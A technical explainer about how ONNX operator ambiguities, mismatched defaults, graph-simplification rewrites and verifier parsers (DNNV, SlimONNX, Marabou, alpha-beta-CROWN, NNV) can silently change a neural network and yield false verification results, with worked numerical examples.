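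In both PyTorch and ONNX, a setting called count_include_pad controls whether average pooling counts the padding. PyTorch counts it by default and ONNX does not. A correct exporter therefore has to write the attribute into the file even when the engineer never set it. An exporter or hand-written conversion that copied only the settings the engineer had chosen would reverse the behaviour. Importers cause the same kind of error when they ignore an attribute, as huenwei-arch reports that TVM does with a setting of the Gelu operator.

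The reversal can produce a false proof. Suppose the real cell in the two-cell window lies between 3.5 and 4.5, and the property is that the pooled value is at least 3. If the padding is not counted, the pooled value equals the cell and the property holds. If the deployed code comes directly from PyTorch and counts the padding, the pooled value is at most 2.25 and the property never holds.

Some tools reject the layer instead. *AveragePool2D considered generic operator if option count_include_pad=False*, a bug report for the deep-learning platform Aidge, describes an importer that treated PyTorch's average pooling as an unknown operator unless the engineer had set `count_include_pad` to False before export. The report's title reverses this condition. Such a failure is inconvenient, but it is hard to mistake for a successful import.

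Padding can be the right amount but in the wrong place. ONNX's automatic modes SAME_UPPER and SAME_LOWER add the same total, but if that total is odd, they put the extra cell at opposite ends. In one pair of ONNX's pooling examples, the same six inputs give (3, 4, 5) in one mode and (2, 3, 4) in the other. According to the documentation for Huawei's Ascend processors, the underlying operators don't distinguish the two modes, which may reduce accuracy. The output of Resize, the operator that enlarges or shrinks images, similarly depends on its coordinate mode. Stretching (0, 1) to four values by linear interpolation gives (0, 0.25, 0.75, 1) in the half-pixel mode and about (0, 0.33, 0.67, 1) in the mode that aligns the corners.

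### What the operator pages leave open

Cordeiro and colleagues used convolution as their main example of ONNX's lack of a formal semantics. In September 2024, they found that ONNX's *Conv* page defined the operator in a single sentence: it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". In late August 2026, the page still had that sentence under every version of the operator, including the latest, from opset 22, and still had no formula.

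The rest of the page is more helpful than the sentence because it describes the shape of each input and the effect of each attribute, and includes worked examples. The description omits that padding consists of zeros, but a reader can infer this from the examples. In the first one, the filter at the top left corner covers the real values 0, 1, 5 and 6, and the expected result is their sum, 12.

But the examples don't show whether the operator reverses the filter before multiplying, which is a more basic question. Convolution does so in mathematics but not in neural networks. For the input (3, 5) and the filter (1, 0), the result is 3 without the reversal and 5 with it. Every filter in the page's examples consists of nine ones, so reversing it has no effect. Since the major frameworks don't reverse the filter, a developer will almost certainly choose correctly, but only by relying on knowledge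 from outside the standard.

Cordeiro and colleagues also objected that some operator pages refer readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details. For the size of the output, the average-pooling page still links to PyTorch's page on max pooling, a different operator, and the link opens whichever version of PyTorch's documentation is current.

Some operator descriptions have improved. For example, average pooling has a setting, ceil_mode, that rounds the output size up instead of down. One example in the operator's documentation has a 2×2 image, one cell of padding on each side, and a 3×3 window that moves three cells at a time. A developer who followed only the output-size formula would get a 2×2 output, but the expected output is 1×1, because the second window in each direction would start in the right or bottom padding. ONNX's comparison of versions 19 and 22 shows that version 22 added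 a sentence excluding such windows.

The correction to division was more consequential. In June 2024, ONNX's *Div* page didn't specify how to round when dividing two integers. −3 divided by 2 is −1.5, which becomes −1 if the software rounds toward zero and −2 if it rounds down. HudsonGraeme reported in *Integer division discrepancy* that ONNX's own implementation rounded down while ONNX Runtime rounded toward zero. By September 2026, the *Div* page required rounding toward zero and included a test with −3 and 2. The other integer tests on the page use only non-negative numbers, for which both rules give the same result.

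ONNX added the rounding rule to the existing versions 6, 7, 13 and 14 of the division operator instead of publishing a new version. The same file declaring opset 14 therefore had a vaguer definition of division in 2024 than it has now. Because the opset number alone doesn't identify the text a tool's developers worked from, an assessor should also record the release or date of the documentation.

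The revised page still doesn't cover division by zero. Integer division by zero crashed ONNX Runtime until *Fix integer division by zero crash in CPU EP Div operator* made it return an error. The page also doesn't cover results that don't fit the number type. For example, −128 divided by −1 is 128, but an 8-bit signed integer can only hold values from −128 to 127. Average pooling can also divide by zero if a window contains only padding and the padding isn't counted. On Ascend hardware, the output may then be 0, infinity, "not a number" or 65,504, the largest finite value in 16-bit floating point.

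Integer overflow matters mainly for quantised networks, which use small integers to save memory and time. ONNX's page for *ConvInteger*, the convolution operator for these networks, allows the running sum to overflow in 32 bits, but the page's summary doesn't define the result. Some hardware wraps around to the most negative number, and some stops at the largest. In eight bits, 127 + 1 gives −128 on the first kind of hardware and 127 on the second, so a property requiring a positive output would be false on the first and true on the second.

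Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) include the same sum in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research centre ONERA. They argue that a precise description of a network must define what happens when a result falls outside the range of its number type. At a more detailed level, it must also fix the order of the arithmetic, because rounding can make the result of a floating-point sum depend on that order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. If the software first adds 1 to −100,000,000, the 1 is lost in rounding and the total is 0. ONNX uses the IEEE 754 standard to represent floating-point numbers, but its convolution page doesn't specify what order to add the products in.

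Even a formula can leave open how an operator behaves in floating-point arithmetic. The opset 13 formula for Softmax divides the exponential of each input by the sum of the exponentials. One of the operator's tests has inputs from 10,000 to 10,003. In 32-bit arithmetic, exponentials overflow to infinity for inputs above about 88.7, so software that applied the formula literally would divide infinity by infinity and return "not a number". The test's expected outputs are between 0.03 and 0.65, which implementations produce by first subtracting the largest input from every input. This doesn't change the mathematical result. A verifier that works with real numbers would correctly prove that the formula's outputs lie between 0 and 1, but that would not hold for deployed code that skipped the subtraction.

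Gaps of this kind are the reason that Jenn, in *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, argued for a stricter ONNX profile for safety-related systems.

### Why silent changes matter most

A disagreement about an operator can stop a tool, give a tensor the wrong shape, or change the numerical values while leaving every shape correct. The outcome depends more on the operator than on the reason for the disagreement.

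| Reason for the disagreement | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Definition changed between opsets | Squeeze in an older file | Wrong shape, then a failure |
| Definition changed between opsets | Softmax on three dimensions | Silent change of values |
| Different defaults | Average pooling in Aidge | Import doesn't recognise the layer |
| Different defaults | Average pooling with the setting left out | Silent change of values |
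| Vague or missing rule | Integer division by zero | Crash, later an error message |
| Vague or missing rule | Pooling windows that start in the padding | Wrong shape |
| Vague or missing rule | Division of negative integers | Silent change of values |

A crash wastes time, but it happens before the verifier can return a verdict. A wrong shape usually causes a crash too, because some later operator expects other dimensions. Broadcasting can hide the mistake, because it lets element-wise operators such as addition and division stretch a dimension of size 1 to match the other input. If pooling produces a 1×1 tensor instead of a 2×2 one, adding it to another 2×2 tensor raises no error but can change the resulting values.

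After a silent change, the verifier can still return "holds", and accuracy tests may not reveal the problem. When a 3×3 average-pooling window moves one cell at a time over a 224×224 image with one cell of padding, counting the padding in the average affects only the outermost ring of outputs, less than 2% of the total. A classifier could therefore still assign the same labels to nearly all the test images. But a robustness proof depends on the worst input in the region, where two labels may have scores so close that a small change at the edge of the image reverses their order.

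## Graph rewrites between export and verification

An exported ONNX file often goes through an optimiser or simplifier before a verifier reads it. These tools make graph rewrites, which are changes to the operator graph that should preserve the function it computes. Exporters already make some rewrites in their optimisation stage, and engineers and verification tools may add more. Each rewrite preserves the function only under certain conditions, and applying it when they don't hold can produce a valid file that describes a different function.

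### Why verifiers need simpler graphs

Verifiers support only a small part of ONNX. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, counted 22 supported operators for the ERAN family of verifiers, 15 for nnenum, and 12 each for Marabou and VeriNet. DNNV, an early attempt to work around this, provided a common front end for 13 verifiers. It read an ONNX file, replaced unsupported structures with supported ones, and translated the result into the chosen verifier's format. Of 223 possible pairs of verifier and benchmark, 68 worked without DNNV and 166 with it. The increase came from translating file formats and properties as well as from the graph rewrites.

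A simpler graph can also give tighter bounds. Suppose one layer copies x into two values and the next subtracts the second from the first, so the output is always 0. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds each copy by [−1, 1] and their difference by [−2, 2]. A tool that first multiplies the two weight matrices gets a single weight of 0, which makes the bound exact. The gain is smaller for verifiers that track linear relationships between layers, since they already avoid this loss.

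Tools don't agree on which form of a graph is simplest. DNNV merged a matrix multiplication and the addition after it into one Gemm operator. A pass described in Microsoft's *ONNX Transformations* splits Gemm back into those two operators, also for compatibility. *SlimONNX* (Ma, 2026) presents a simplifier written for verification. Ma argues that ordinary optimisers aim to make a network run fast, and may combine so many layers into one step that a verifier can no longer analyse each layer.

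### Removing nodes and computing constants in advance

Constant folding preserves the function if the inputs to the folded calculation are fixed, the operator isn't random, and the folding tool gives the same results as the deployed software. The first condition fails if the file lists its weights as inputs that a user can override, because the folded result would not reflect the new weights. The last fails if the folding tool rounds a negative integer division down and the deployed software rounds it toward zero.

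Other rewrites delete nodes that do nothing. DNNV removed explicit Identity nodes, concatenations with a single input, and Flatten nodes whose input was already flat. A node qualifies if it returns its input unchanged, with the same shape, for every input the network can receive. Adding zeros can change the shape through broadcasting. For example, adding a 2×2 tensor of zeros to a 1×2 tensor produces a 2×2 tensor, so a tool needs reliable shape information before it deletes the addition. It also has to keep the names and order of the network's inputs and outputs, because the verification query refers to them.

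Dropout passes its input through unchanged in evaluation mode, so a simplifier can delete the dropout node. If someone exported the file in training mode by mistake, the deletion makes a random function deterministic. The verifier can then analyse the network, but a product that runs the original file still drops values at random. The deletion also removes a visible sign that the export went wrong.

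DNNV also moved activation functions, such as the ReLU, ahead of an operator that only reshapes the tensor. This is safe because a ReLU treats each number separately, so its result doesn't depend on how the numbers are arranged. The same move would be wrong for Softmax, which normalises numbers in groups.

### Merging linear operations

Two linear layers in a row, with weights W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂, compute

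W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

One linear layer with weight W₂W₁ and bias W₂b₁ + b₂ can replace two consecutive linear layers, provided that no non-linear function such as ReLU stands between them and nothing else in the graph uses the intermediate result. Merging a matrix multiplication and an addition into Gemm also requires the multiplication to produce a two-dimensional tensor, because Gemm accepts only two-dimensional tensors. Ma's code checks this condition.

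A convolution computes weighted sums of its inputs, so a tool can write it as one large matrix for a verifier that handles only fully connected layers. For example, with three inputs, the filter (2, −1) and no padding, the outputs are 2x₁ − x₂ and 2x₂ − x₃, so the matrix has the rows (2, −1, 0) and (0, 2, −1).

The input size has to be fixed, and the matrix has to reproduce the convolution's padding, step size and channel grouping. The tool must also flatten the image in the order the next layer uses. If the tool lists the pixels channel by channel and the next layer takes all channels of each pixel together, the sizes match but the values are in the wrong places.

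The main practical obstacle to rewriting a convolution as a matrix multiplication is the size of the matrix. Sixteen 3×3 filters on a three-channel 32×32 image have 432 weights, but with one cell of padding, the equivalent matrix has about 50 million entries, more than 99% of them zero. DNNV didn't include this rewrite, so Reluplex, an early verifier without support for convolutions, still couldn't run on the convolutional benchmarks.

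DNNV could also move a separate padding node into the convolution or max pooling after it. Shriver and colleagues state no conditions for this merge, but each operator needs a different one. A convolution pads with zeros, so the separate node must do the same. Max pooling normally ignores its own padding. If a window contains only a padded 0 and a real value of −3, the maximum is 0 with the separate node and −3 after the merge. Merging zero padding into max pooling is safe after a ReLU, because a ReLU's outputs are never negative.

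### Folding batch normalisation

Batch normalisation in evaluation mode is a linear operation with fixed numbers, so a simplifier can absorb it into the layer before it. Let that layer compute y = Wx + b. The normalisation subtracts a stored mean μ, divides by the square root of a stored variance σ² plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

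BN(y) = γ(y − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Substituting Wx + b for y and collecting the terms with x gives a single layer W'x + b' with

W' = γW/√(σ² + ε) and b' = γ(b − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

For example, if W = 2, b = 1, γ = 3, μ = 5, σ² = 4, β = 0.5 and ε is negligible, the square root is 2, so W' = 3 × 2 / 2 = 3 and b' = 3 × (1 − 5) / 2 + 0.5 = −5.5. At x = 1, the original layer gives 3, and the normalisation turns this into 3 × (3 − 5) / 2 + 0.5 = −2.5. The folded layer also gives 3 − 5.5 = −2.5. For a convolution, the same formulas apply to each output channel with that channel's statistics.

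The derivation assumes evaluation mode and constant parameters, and that only the normalisation uses y. If a skip connection carries y to a later layer, that layer should receive 3 at x = 1, but a tool that replaces y with the folded result would pass on −2.5. Ma's code therefore counts the nodes that use the output and folds only if there is exactly one.

A rewrite can also introduce small numerical differences by mixing number types. Ma spent days tracing differences of about 10⁻⁸ to a fold that combined 32-bit weights with 64-bit normalisation parameters, and fixed the problem by converting the result back to the original weights' type.

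A wrong ε is harder to notice. Suppose a channel has σ² = 0.0001 and the file specifies ε = 0.00001, but the simplifier uses 0.001. The square root comes out as √0.0011, about 0.0332, instead of √0.00011, about 0.0105, so the scale shrinks by a factor of √10, about 3.16. With W = γ = 1 and b = μ = β = 0, inputs between −0.01 and 0.01 should produce outputs of up to 0.95, but the folded layer never exceeds 0.31. A verifier would report that the output stays below 0.5, which is false for deployed code that uses the right ε. In a channel with σ² = 4, the same mistake changes the scale by only about 0.01%, so most of a network can look correct while a few channels with little variance are badly wrong.

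When the normalisation comes before a convolution, folding can also change the results at padded edges. Suppose the normalisation adds 1 and the convolution sums two neighbouring cells, with a padded zero at the left edge. If the first real cell is 4, the normalisation makes it 5 and the convolution returns 0 + 5 = 5. Folding adds 1 to the convolution's bias for each of the two cells, so the bias becomes 2 and the result is 0 + 4 + 2 = 6. The extra 1 comes from the padded cell, which the original normalisation never shifted. Results away from the edge are still correct.

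Ma warns against this fold when the convolution has padding and the normalisation has a non-zero β. The warning should be slightly broader, because the error comes from the shift β − γμ/√(σ² + ε), which can be non-zero even if β is 0. In one place, Ma describes the problem with the layers reversed, but padding causes no error in that order because the convolution comes before the normalisation.

If no suitable layer is next to the normalisation, a tool can convert the normalisation into a separate convolution, as DNNV did. AMD's *ONNX Model Passes* documents such a conversion in its quantisation toolkit. The conversion uses a 1×1 filter for each channel, and applies only when the input is four-dimensional and all the normalisation parameters are stored as constants. In AMD's *Source code for quark.onnx.optimize*, the new weight is γ/√(σ² + ε) and the new bias is β − μγ/√(σ² + ε), which are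 the formulas above with W = 1 and b = 0.

### Real numbers and rounding

These derivations use ordinary algebra, which holds for real numbers but not always for floating-point ones. George and colleagues define separate functions for the same graph, depending on whether its values are real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals. A rewrite can preserve one of these functions and change another.

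For example, a rewrite might merge a layer that adds 100,000,000 to its input x with a following layer that subtracts the same number. Over the real numbers, the two separate layers and the merged layer all compute the same result, x. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, rounding in the addition loses any x between 1 and 2, so the separate layers return 0 while the merged layer returns x.

| Rewrite, with its conditions met | Over the real numbers | In floating point |
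|---|---|---|
| Removing identity nodes and inactive dropout | Exact | Exact |
| Moving a ReLU past a reshape | Exact | Exact |
| Constant folding | Exact | Exact if the tool rounds as the deployed code does |
| Matrix multiplication and addition into Gemm | Exact | Rounding may differ |
| Merging linear layers | Exact | Rounding may differ |
| Folding batch normalisation | Exact | Rounding may differ |
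| Convolution into a matrix product | Exact | Rounding may differ if the order of addition changes |

The middle column applies to the formulas, before the simplifier saves the new weights. With W = γ = 1 and σ² = 2, the folded weight is about 1/√2, which has no exact 32-bit representation. The simplifier stores a rounded value, with a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so even a verifier that works with real numbers analyses a slightly different function from the one in the original file.

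Rewrites that are exact in both columns can't make a true property false or a false one true, but they can change an "unknown" verdict into a definite one by making the analysis easier. Where only rounding differs, a "holds" or "violated" verdict is usually at risk only if its margin is smaller than the rounding difference. That difference can be large when a network adds and subtracts very large numbers, as the merge of the two layers above shows. A rewrite whose conditions aren't met, such as the fold with the wrong ε, can reverse either verdict by a wide margin.

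One step in DNNV had the opposite weakness, as it was exact in floating point but not over the real numbers. Some verifiers accepted only certain forms of property, so DNNV added layers to the network to detect violations. If an output y violates the property whenever y ≤ 3, an added neuron can compute ReLU(y − 3), which is 0 exactly when there is a violation. For the strict condition y < 3, DNNV replaced 3 with the largest representable number below it, about 2.9999998 in 32-bit arithmetic. No floating-point output can fall between the two, but a real-valued one can, and the rewritten property would miss that violation. Shriver and colleagues acknowledge that their proof relies on this gap between floating-point numbers.

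### Differential testing of the ONNX Optimizer

In *DiTOX*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) tested how well the widely used ONNX Optimizer preserves the outputs of real networks. Their tool, also called DiTOX (originally OODTE), runs a network before and after optimisation on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The ONNX Optimizer is part of the official ONNX project, and the more popular ONNX Simplifier is built on it. The Optimizer offers 47 passes, each making one type of rewrite, but by default it applies only those that merge or eliminate nodes.

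The researchers took 130 models from the ONNX Model Hub: 93 image classifiers, 30 models for object detection or segmentation, and seven language models. They ran the image models on 5,500 photographs. When an optimised model crashed or gave different results, they optimised the original again with one pass at a time to find the pass responsible.

With the default settings, the optimiser crashed or produced an invalid model for 12 of the 130 models. It changed the outputs of 34 models (28 classifiers, five object detection models and one language model), though the change in the language model was negligible. The classifiers' top-ranked label never changed. For most of the affected classifier architectures, the ranking of the ten most likely labels changed on at most three of the 5,500 photographs. A version of ResNet50 was by far the worst, with changes in the top ten for 13% of the photographs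 and in the top five for 2%. For the object detector YOLOv3, the labels stayed the same, but the boxes around the objects overlapped the original ones by only 85% on average.

Louloudakis and Rajan traced the changed outputs to two faults. The optimiser silently upgraded older files from version 3 of the ONNX format to version 4, which affected models with opsets 7 to 9. The pass for folding batch normalisation into a convolution also sometimes failed to fold. In EfficientNet-Lite4, a classifier, it left the normalisation formula spread across several nodes instead of producing one adjusted convolution.

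The study treats every difference as unexpected because the optimiser doesn't change the numerical precision. That seems too strict for folding, which can change the rounding and so swap two labels with nearly equal scores. For classifiers, the study compared rankings, not scores, so it can't distinguish such a swap from a real error. Rounding is a plausible explanation for a change on one photograph in 5,500, but much less so for the 13% in ResNet50 or the displaced boxes.

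The study found 15 bugs in the optimiser, 14 of them new. Twelve caused crashes, two changed outputs and one left unused constants in the file. The bugs affected nine of the 47 passes, including some that are off by default, as well as the optimiser's general handling of files. The developers acknowledged all the reports but have not necessarily fixed the bugs.

The unchanged top labels are only mildly reassuring for a verifier's user, because the study provides no bound on how far the optimiser moved the scores. The models also used opsets 7 to 12, so the results may not apply to files from current exporters.

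### When tools simplify and what they keep

DNNV simplified the network as part of the verification run. Shriver and colleagues formally state the goal as N'(x) = N(x) for every x, where N is the original network and N' is the simplified one. When a verifier found a counterexample, DNNV ran the network on it to confirm the violation, but it had no comparable check for a "holds" verdict. DNNV could convert its internal graph back to ONNX, though, so a user could write out the simplified network and examine it.

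SlimONNX runs as a separate step before verification and saves the rewritten network as an ONNX file, which the engineer can inspect and give to any verifier. The optional rewrites are off by default. Ma supplies settings for the 23 benchmarks of the 2024 verification competition. The settings for ACAS Xu, for example, switch on constant folding and the merging of linear layers, while those for one image generator switch off the fold that fails with padding.

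Whatever the settings, SlimONNX converts every file to opset 20, simplifies Gemm nodes and sorts the graph. The opset conversion matters for operators like Softmax, whose definition changed between opsets 11 and 20. For an opset 11 file, the converter has to add nodes that reproduce the old flattening wherever the two definitions differ.

To validate the tool, Ma ran the original and simplified models on random inputs (ten in the published example) and accepted relative differences of 10⁻⁵ and absolute differences of 10⁻⁶. All the benchmark models with test data passed. Ma warns, however, that a change of only 10⁻¹⁰ could invalidate a verification result, and these tolerances are too loose to detect a change that small. Such a change hardly matters when the proof's margin is well above 10⁻⁵, but ten random inputs can't rule out larger differences on other inputs.

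Early versions of SlimONNX sometimes produced different graphs from the same model. Ma fixed this by sorting the nodes and constants, so a reviewer can repeat the simplification with the same version and settings and check that the result is identical.

Other verifiers may simplify a graph while loading it, and this behavior can change between versions, so an assessor has to check the documentation or loading code of the version in use. If the verifier discards the simplified graph, a reviewer can't compare it with the original file. According to Microsoft, ONNX Runtime also rewrites some models when it loads them, so even a saved file may differ from the graph that runs.

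## How verifiers read ONNX files and handle layers they do not support

After any simplification, the verifier's parser reads the ONNX file and builds the internal representation h. Parsers do this in very different ways. Some rebuild the network in a training framework, while others write it out as equations or import it into a separate mathematics program. Parsers also have to connect the property to the right numbers in the network and handle any layer that the verifier can't analyse.

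### One file in three parsers

A small invented file shows how the designs differ. Its input is a 2×3 greyscale image, stored as a tensor of shape (1, 1, 2, 3) for batch, channels, height and width. A Flatten node arranges the six pixels row by row into a vector, a Gemm node computes their weighted sum with weights (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and a ReLU node follows. The output is ReLU(x₀ − x₁), where x₀ is the top left pixel and x₁ is the pixel to its right.

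α,β-CROWN converts the file back into a PyTorch model, using its own version of a package called onnx2pytorch. *TorchONNX*, a 2026 blog post about a rival converter, describes onnx2pytorch as an interpreter that goes through the ONNX nodes in a loop when the model runs. The verifier then calculates bounds for the PyTorch operations, which here are a flattening, a linear layer and a ReLU. PyTorch lists an image's dimensions in the same order as ONNX, so the pixels stay in place. The batch dimension stays too, and the verifier can use it to analyse many pieces of a split region at once. This fails if the graph itself fixes the batch size. A node that reshapes its input to (1, 6) works for one image but not for two, which have 12 pixels.

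Attributes become settings of the PyTorch layers, so the mismatched defaults for average pooling can also cause errors when converting from ONNX to PyTorch. If a file omits `count_include_pad`, ONNX excludes padding from the average, but a converter that copied only the attributes in the file would produce a PyTorch layer that includes it.

Two such mistakes can cancel out. Suppose the trained model f counts the padding, the exporter omits the attribute, and the converter ignores it. The rebuilt model h then equals f, but the ONNX file g describes a different function. An engineer who compares h with f will find no difference, yet the proof doesn't apply to a product that runs g. Round trips from PyTorch to ONNX and back are common. *abCROWN*, a documentation page for the robust training library CTRAIN, describes exporting the PyTorch model to ONNX for α,β-CROWN, which converts it back to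 PyTorch. It's therefore better to compare h with g. α,β-CROWN's version of onnx2pytorch has a debugging option that compares each intermediate result with the one from ONNX Runtime, which helps find the layer where they start to differ.

Marabou translates the file into equations and piecewise-linear constraints, which are conditions made up of straight pieces, like the two halves of a ReLU. The example becomes a = x₀ − x₁ and y = ReLU(a). The Flatten node needs no equation because it only rearranges variables. A convolution's padding and step size would not appear in the equations either, because they determine which variables go into each equation. To check them, a reviewer has to work backwards from the equations or run the network on test inputs.

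Marabou's *ONNX Example* takes element 0 of the input variables to remove the first dimension, which is the batch size according to a comment in the code. If the first dimension were time steps, the same line would select only the first step. Marabou also lets the user name the nodes where the network starts and ends. By default, it treats the last operation as the output, which may be wrong for a file with several outputs.

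The third design imports the network into MATLAB, the mathematics program that NNV runs in. In MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a script converts the collision avoidance networks from ONNX files to MATLAB's MAT format before verification begins.

MATLAB's image layers take dimensions in the order height, width, channels, batch, and MATLAB stores arrays column by column. The importer therefore has to rearrange either the pixels or the weights of the example file. If it did neither, the flattened pixels would be in the order x₀, x₃, x₁, x₄, x₂, x₅, and the network would compute ReLU(x₀ − x₃), where x₀ is the top left pixel and x₃ is the one below it. Suppose x₀ and x₃ lie between 0.8 and 1, x₁ lies between 0 and 0.2, and the property is that the output is at most 0.3. The misread network's output never exceeds 0.2, so the verifier reports "holds", even though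 the network in the file returns at least 0.6 everywhere in the region.

| | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | MATLAB import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of parsing | PyTorch model | Equations and constraints | MATLAB network |
| Batch dimension | Stays first | The example selects element 0 | Moves to the end for images |
| Image layout | Same order as ONNX | Variables numbered by the parser | Height and width come before channels |
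| Attributes | Become PyTorch settings | Absorbed into the equations | Become MATLAB layer settings |

MathWorks added another way to verify the same networks in MATLAB release R2026a. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* verifies them "in native ONNX model format", which avoids converting them to MATLAB's format, but α,β-CROWN still converts the files to PyTorch. Running both methods is a useful check because their separate importers are unlikely to introduce the same error.

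The nnenum verifier avoids part of the translation by running linear layers in ONNX Runtime. To find a linear layer's output set, it only needs to run the layer on the centre of the input set and on each direction in which the set extends. For the layer 2x + 1 and the input interval from −1 to 1, the centre 0 maps to 1. The input half-width is 1, so the output half-width is the result for 1 minus the result for 0, which is 3 − 1 = 2. The output interval is therefore −1 to 3. Ladner and colleagues report that nnenum can handle convolutions with arbitrary parameters this way. Its developers don't have to program the padding rules, but they still have to identify which layers are linear and write their own code for the ReLU.

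### Connecting the property to the right numbers

A VNN-LIB 1.0 query names the network's inputs X0, X1 and so on, and its outputs Y0, Y1 and so on, without giving the shape of either tensor. The verifier flattens the input tensor and matches the variables to its elements by position, so the query has to number the inputs in the same order.

A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 inputs. If the file puts channels first, as PyTorch does, X1024 is the green value of the top left pixel. If channels come last, as they usually do in TensorFlow, X1024 is the green value of the pixel in row 11, column 22. A script that uses the wrong order produces the right number of bounds, but they describe a region around a scrambled image. A verifier could well prove that the network gives every image in that region the same label.

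Reading the query is unlikely to reveal the mistake. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a robustness property that takes one line in mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. A quicker check is to run the network in ONNX Runtime on the centre of the query's input region, keeping the values in the query's order, and compare the scores with those for the original photograph.

The user also has to negate the output property by hand, because the query describes a counterexample. To prove that the first score, Y0, is always higher than the second, Y1, the user has to write the condition Y0 ≤ Y1. If the user writes Y0 > Y1 instead, a result of "holds" means that the first score is never higher. A parser that read "≤" as "<" would miss a counterexample in which both scores are equal.

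Each verifier had its own parser for VNN-LIB 1.0, and according to Ladner and colleagues these parsers differed slightly in the syntax they accepted. Roy and colleagues describe the variants as mutually incompatible. Version 2.0, announced on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025, declares tensor shapes and uses positions such as X[0,2]. All the regular benchmarks in the 2026 competition came in both versions, and the tools fell back on version 1.0 when they couldn't read something in version 2.0. An assessor should therefore record which version of the query the verifier used, since both may be in the same folder.

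When VNN-LIB 1.0 can't express a property, benchmark designers sometimes build part of it into the network. One 2026 benchmark checks whether a neural network that predicts the operation of a power grid respects physical limits. The limits involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB 1.0 doesn't support, so the designers added them to the ONNX file as extra layers. In another benchmark, the output condition depends on the input, so the designers added a connection that copies the input to the output. Before a proof about such a file can be applied to the deployed network, someone has to confirm that the original part is unchanged and the added layers express the property correctly.

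### A radius that shrinks to a quarter

Many image classifiers normalise their inputs by subtracting a mean μ from each pixel and dividing by a standard deviation σ. If this happens outside the ONNX file, the query has to describe normalised values. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between the real problem's inputs and the network's inputs.

Let p be a pixel value between 0 and 1, and let z = (p − μ)/σ be its normalised value. Normalisation divides differences between pixel values by σ, so a radius of r around z corresponds to a radius of σr around p. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.01 after normalisation covers only 0.0025 in the original pixels. To cover 0.01 in the original pixels, the radius in the query would have to be 0.04.

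| Radius in the query, after normalisation | Radius in original pixels from 0 to 1 | Radius in grey levels from 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.64 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 2.55 |

The last column shows the effect on ordinary 8-bit images, whose pixels take only whole grey levels. A radius of 0.64 grey levels contains no 8-bit image except the original, so the verifier may have taken hours to prove what a single run of the network would have shown. The intended radius would let each pixel change by up to two levels in either direction. The proof is correct in both cases, but reporting "robust to changes of 0.01" without units would be misleading for the smaller radius.

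Colour images often have a different standard deviation for each channel. With σ = 0.2 for red and 0.25 for green, a radius of 0.01 in the original pixels becomes a normalised radius of 0.05 for red and 0.04 for green. Using the same normalised radius for all channels would cover a different range of original pixel values in each.

Scripts also clip the region to the range of valid pixels, which must be in the same units as the region. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, valid normalised values run from −2 to 2. A pixel of 0.3 becomes −0.8, and a normalised radius of 0.04 gives an interval from −0.84 to −0.76. If the script clips this to the range from 0 to 1, the lower bound becomes 0 and the upper bound stays at −0.76. No number satisfies both bounds, so the region is empty and contains no counterexamples. A verifier that doesn't check for empty regions could then report "holds" whatever the network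 computes.

The engineer can avoid these conversions by adding the subtraction and division to the ONNX file as its first layers. The query then uses the original pixel values, and the proof covers the normalisation too. But the deployed code must not normalise the input again. With the same μ and σ, normalising a pixel of 0.6 once gives 0.4, and normalising it twice gives −0.4.

Other preparation usually happens outside the ONNX file. The MetaRoom benchmark, for example, concerns small camera movements, some of only a hundredth of a millimetre. Its input region is defined by limits, calculated in advance, on how much each pixel can change during the movement. The region also contains images that no camera movement would produce, which can make the proof harder but doesn't invalidate it. If the limits are too narrow, a result of "holds" doesn't cover the whole movement, and the verifier cannot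 detect this.

### What to do with an unsupported layer

When a verifier doesn't support a layer, rejecting the file is the safest response. The team gets an error message instead of a proof, which avoids the risk of a false proof. In the 2026 competition, Bright supported only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. Agate couldn't read operators whose output shape depends on the input values, such as some forms of slicing.

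Often the developer can express the layer through supported operators. The larger of two numbers, for example, is

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

The maximum of a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a). For a = 3 and b = 5, this gives 3 + 2 = 5. A leaky ReLU with slope α equals ReLU(x) − α × ReLU(−x), which gives −0.1 for x = −1 and α = 0.1. These identities hold for all real numbers, so a property proved with the ReLU version also holds with the original layer. In floating-point arithmetic, however, rounding can break them. If a = −100,000,000 and b = 1, the maximum is 1, but the formula returns 0 in 32-bit arithmetic because b − a rounds to 100,000,000.

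A verifier can also over-approximate a layer by replacing its exact outputs with a range that contains them. If the input of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between about 0.269 and 0.731. If the verifier uses the wider range from 0.26 to 0.74 and proves that the output stays below 0.8, the proof also applies to the real sigmoid. It can't prove the true claim that the output stays below 0.735, so the verdict is "unknown". If a programming error made the upper bound 0.7, the verifier could report that the output stays below 0.72, which is false. PyRAT's developers say that their bounds account for floating-point rounding on ordinary processors (CPUs). They don't make that claim for graphics processors, so it matters which kind of processor ran the proof.

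Replacing a layer with one that is only similar is much riskier than replacing it with an equivalent one. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, calculates the mean and standard deviation from the current input, while batch normalisation in evaluation mode uses stored values. Ignoring the learned scale and shift, both return (−1, 1) for the input (1, 3) if the stored mean is 2 and the stored standard deviation is 1. For (11, 13), layer normalisation still returns (−1, 1), but batch normalisation returns (9, 11). A proof about one therefore does not apply to the other unless someone also proves a bound on their difference within the input region being verified.

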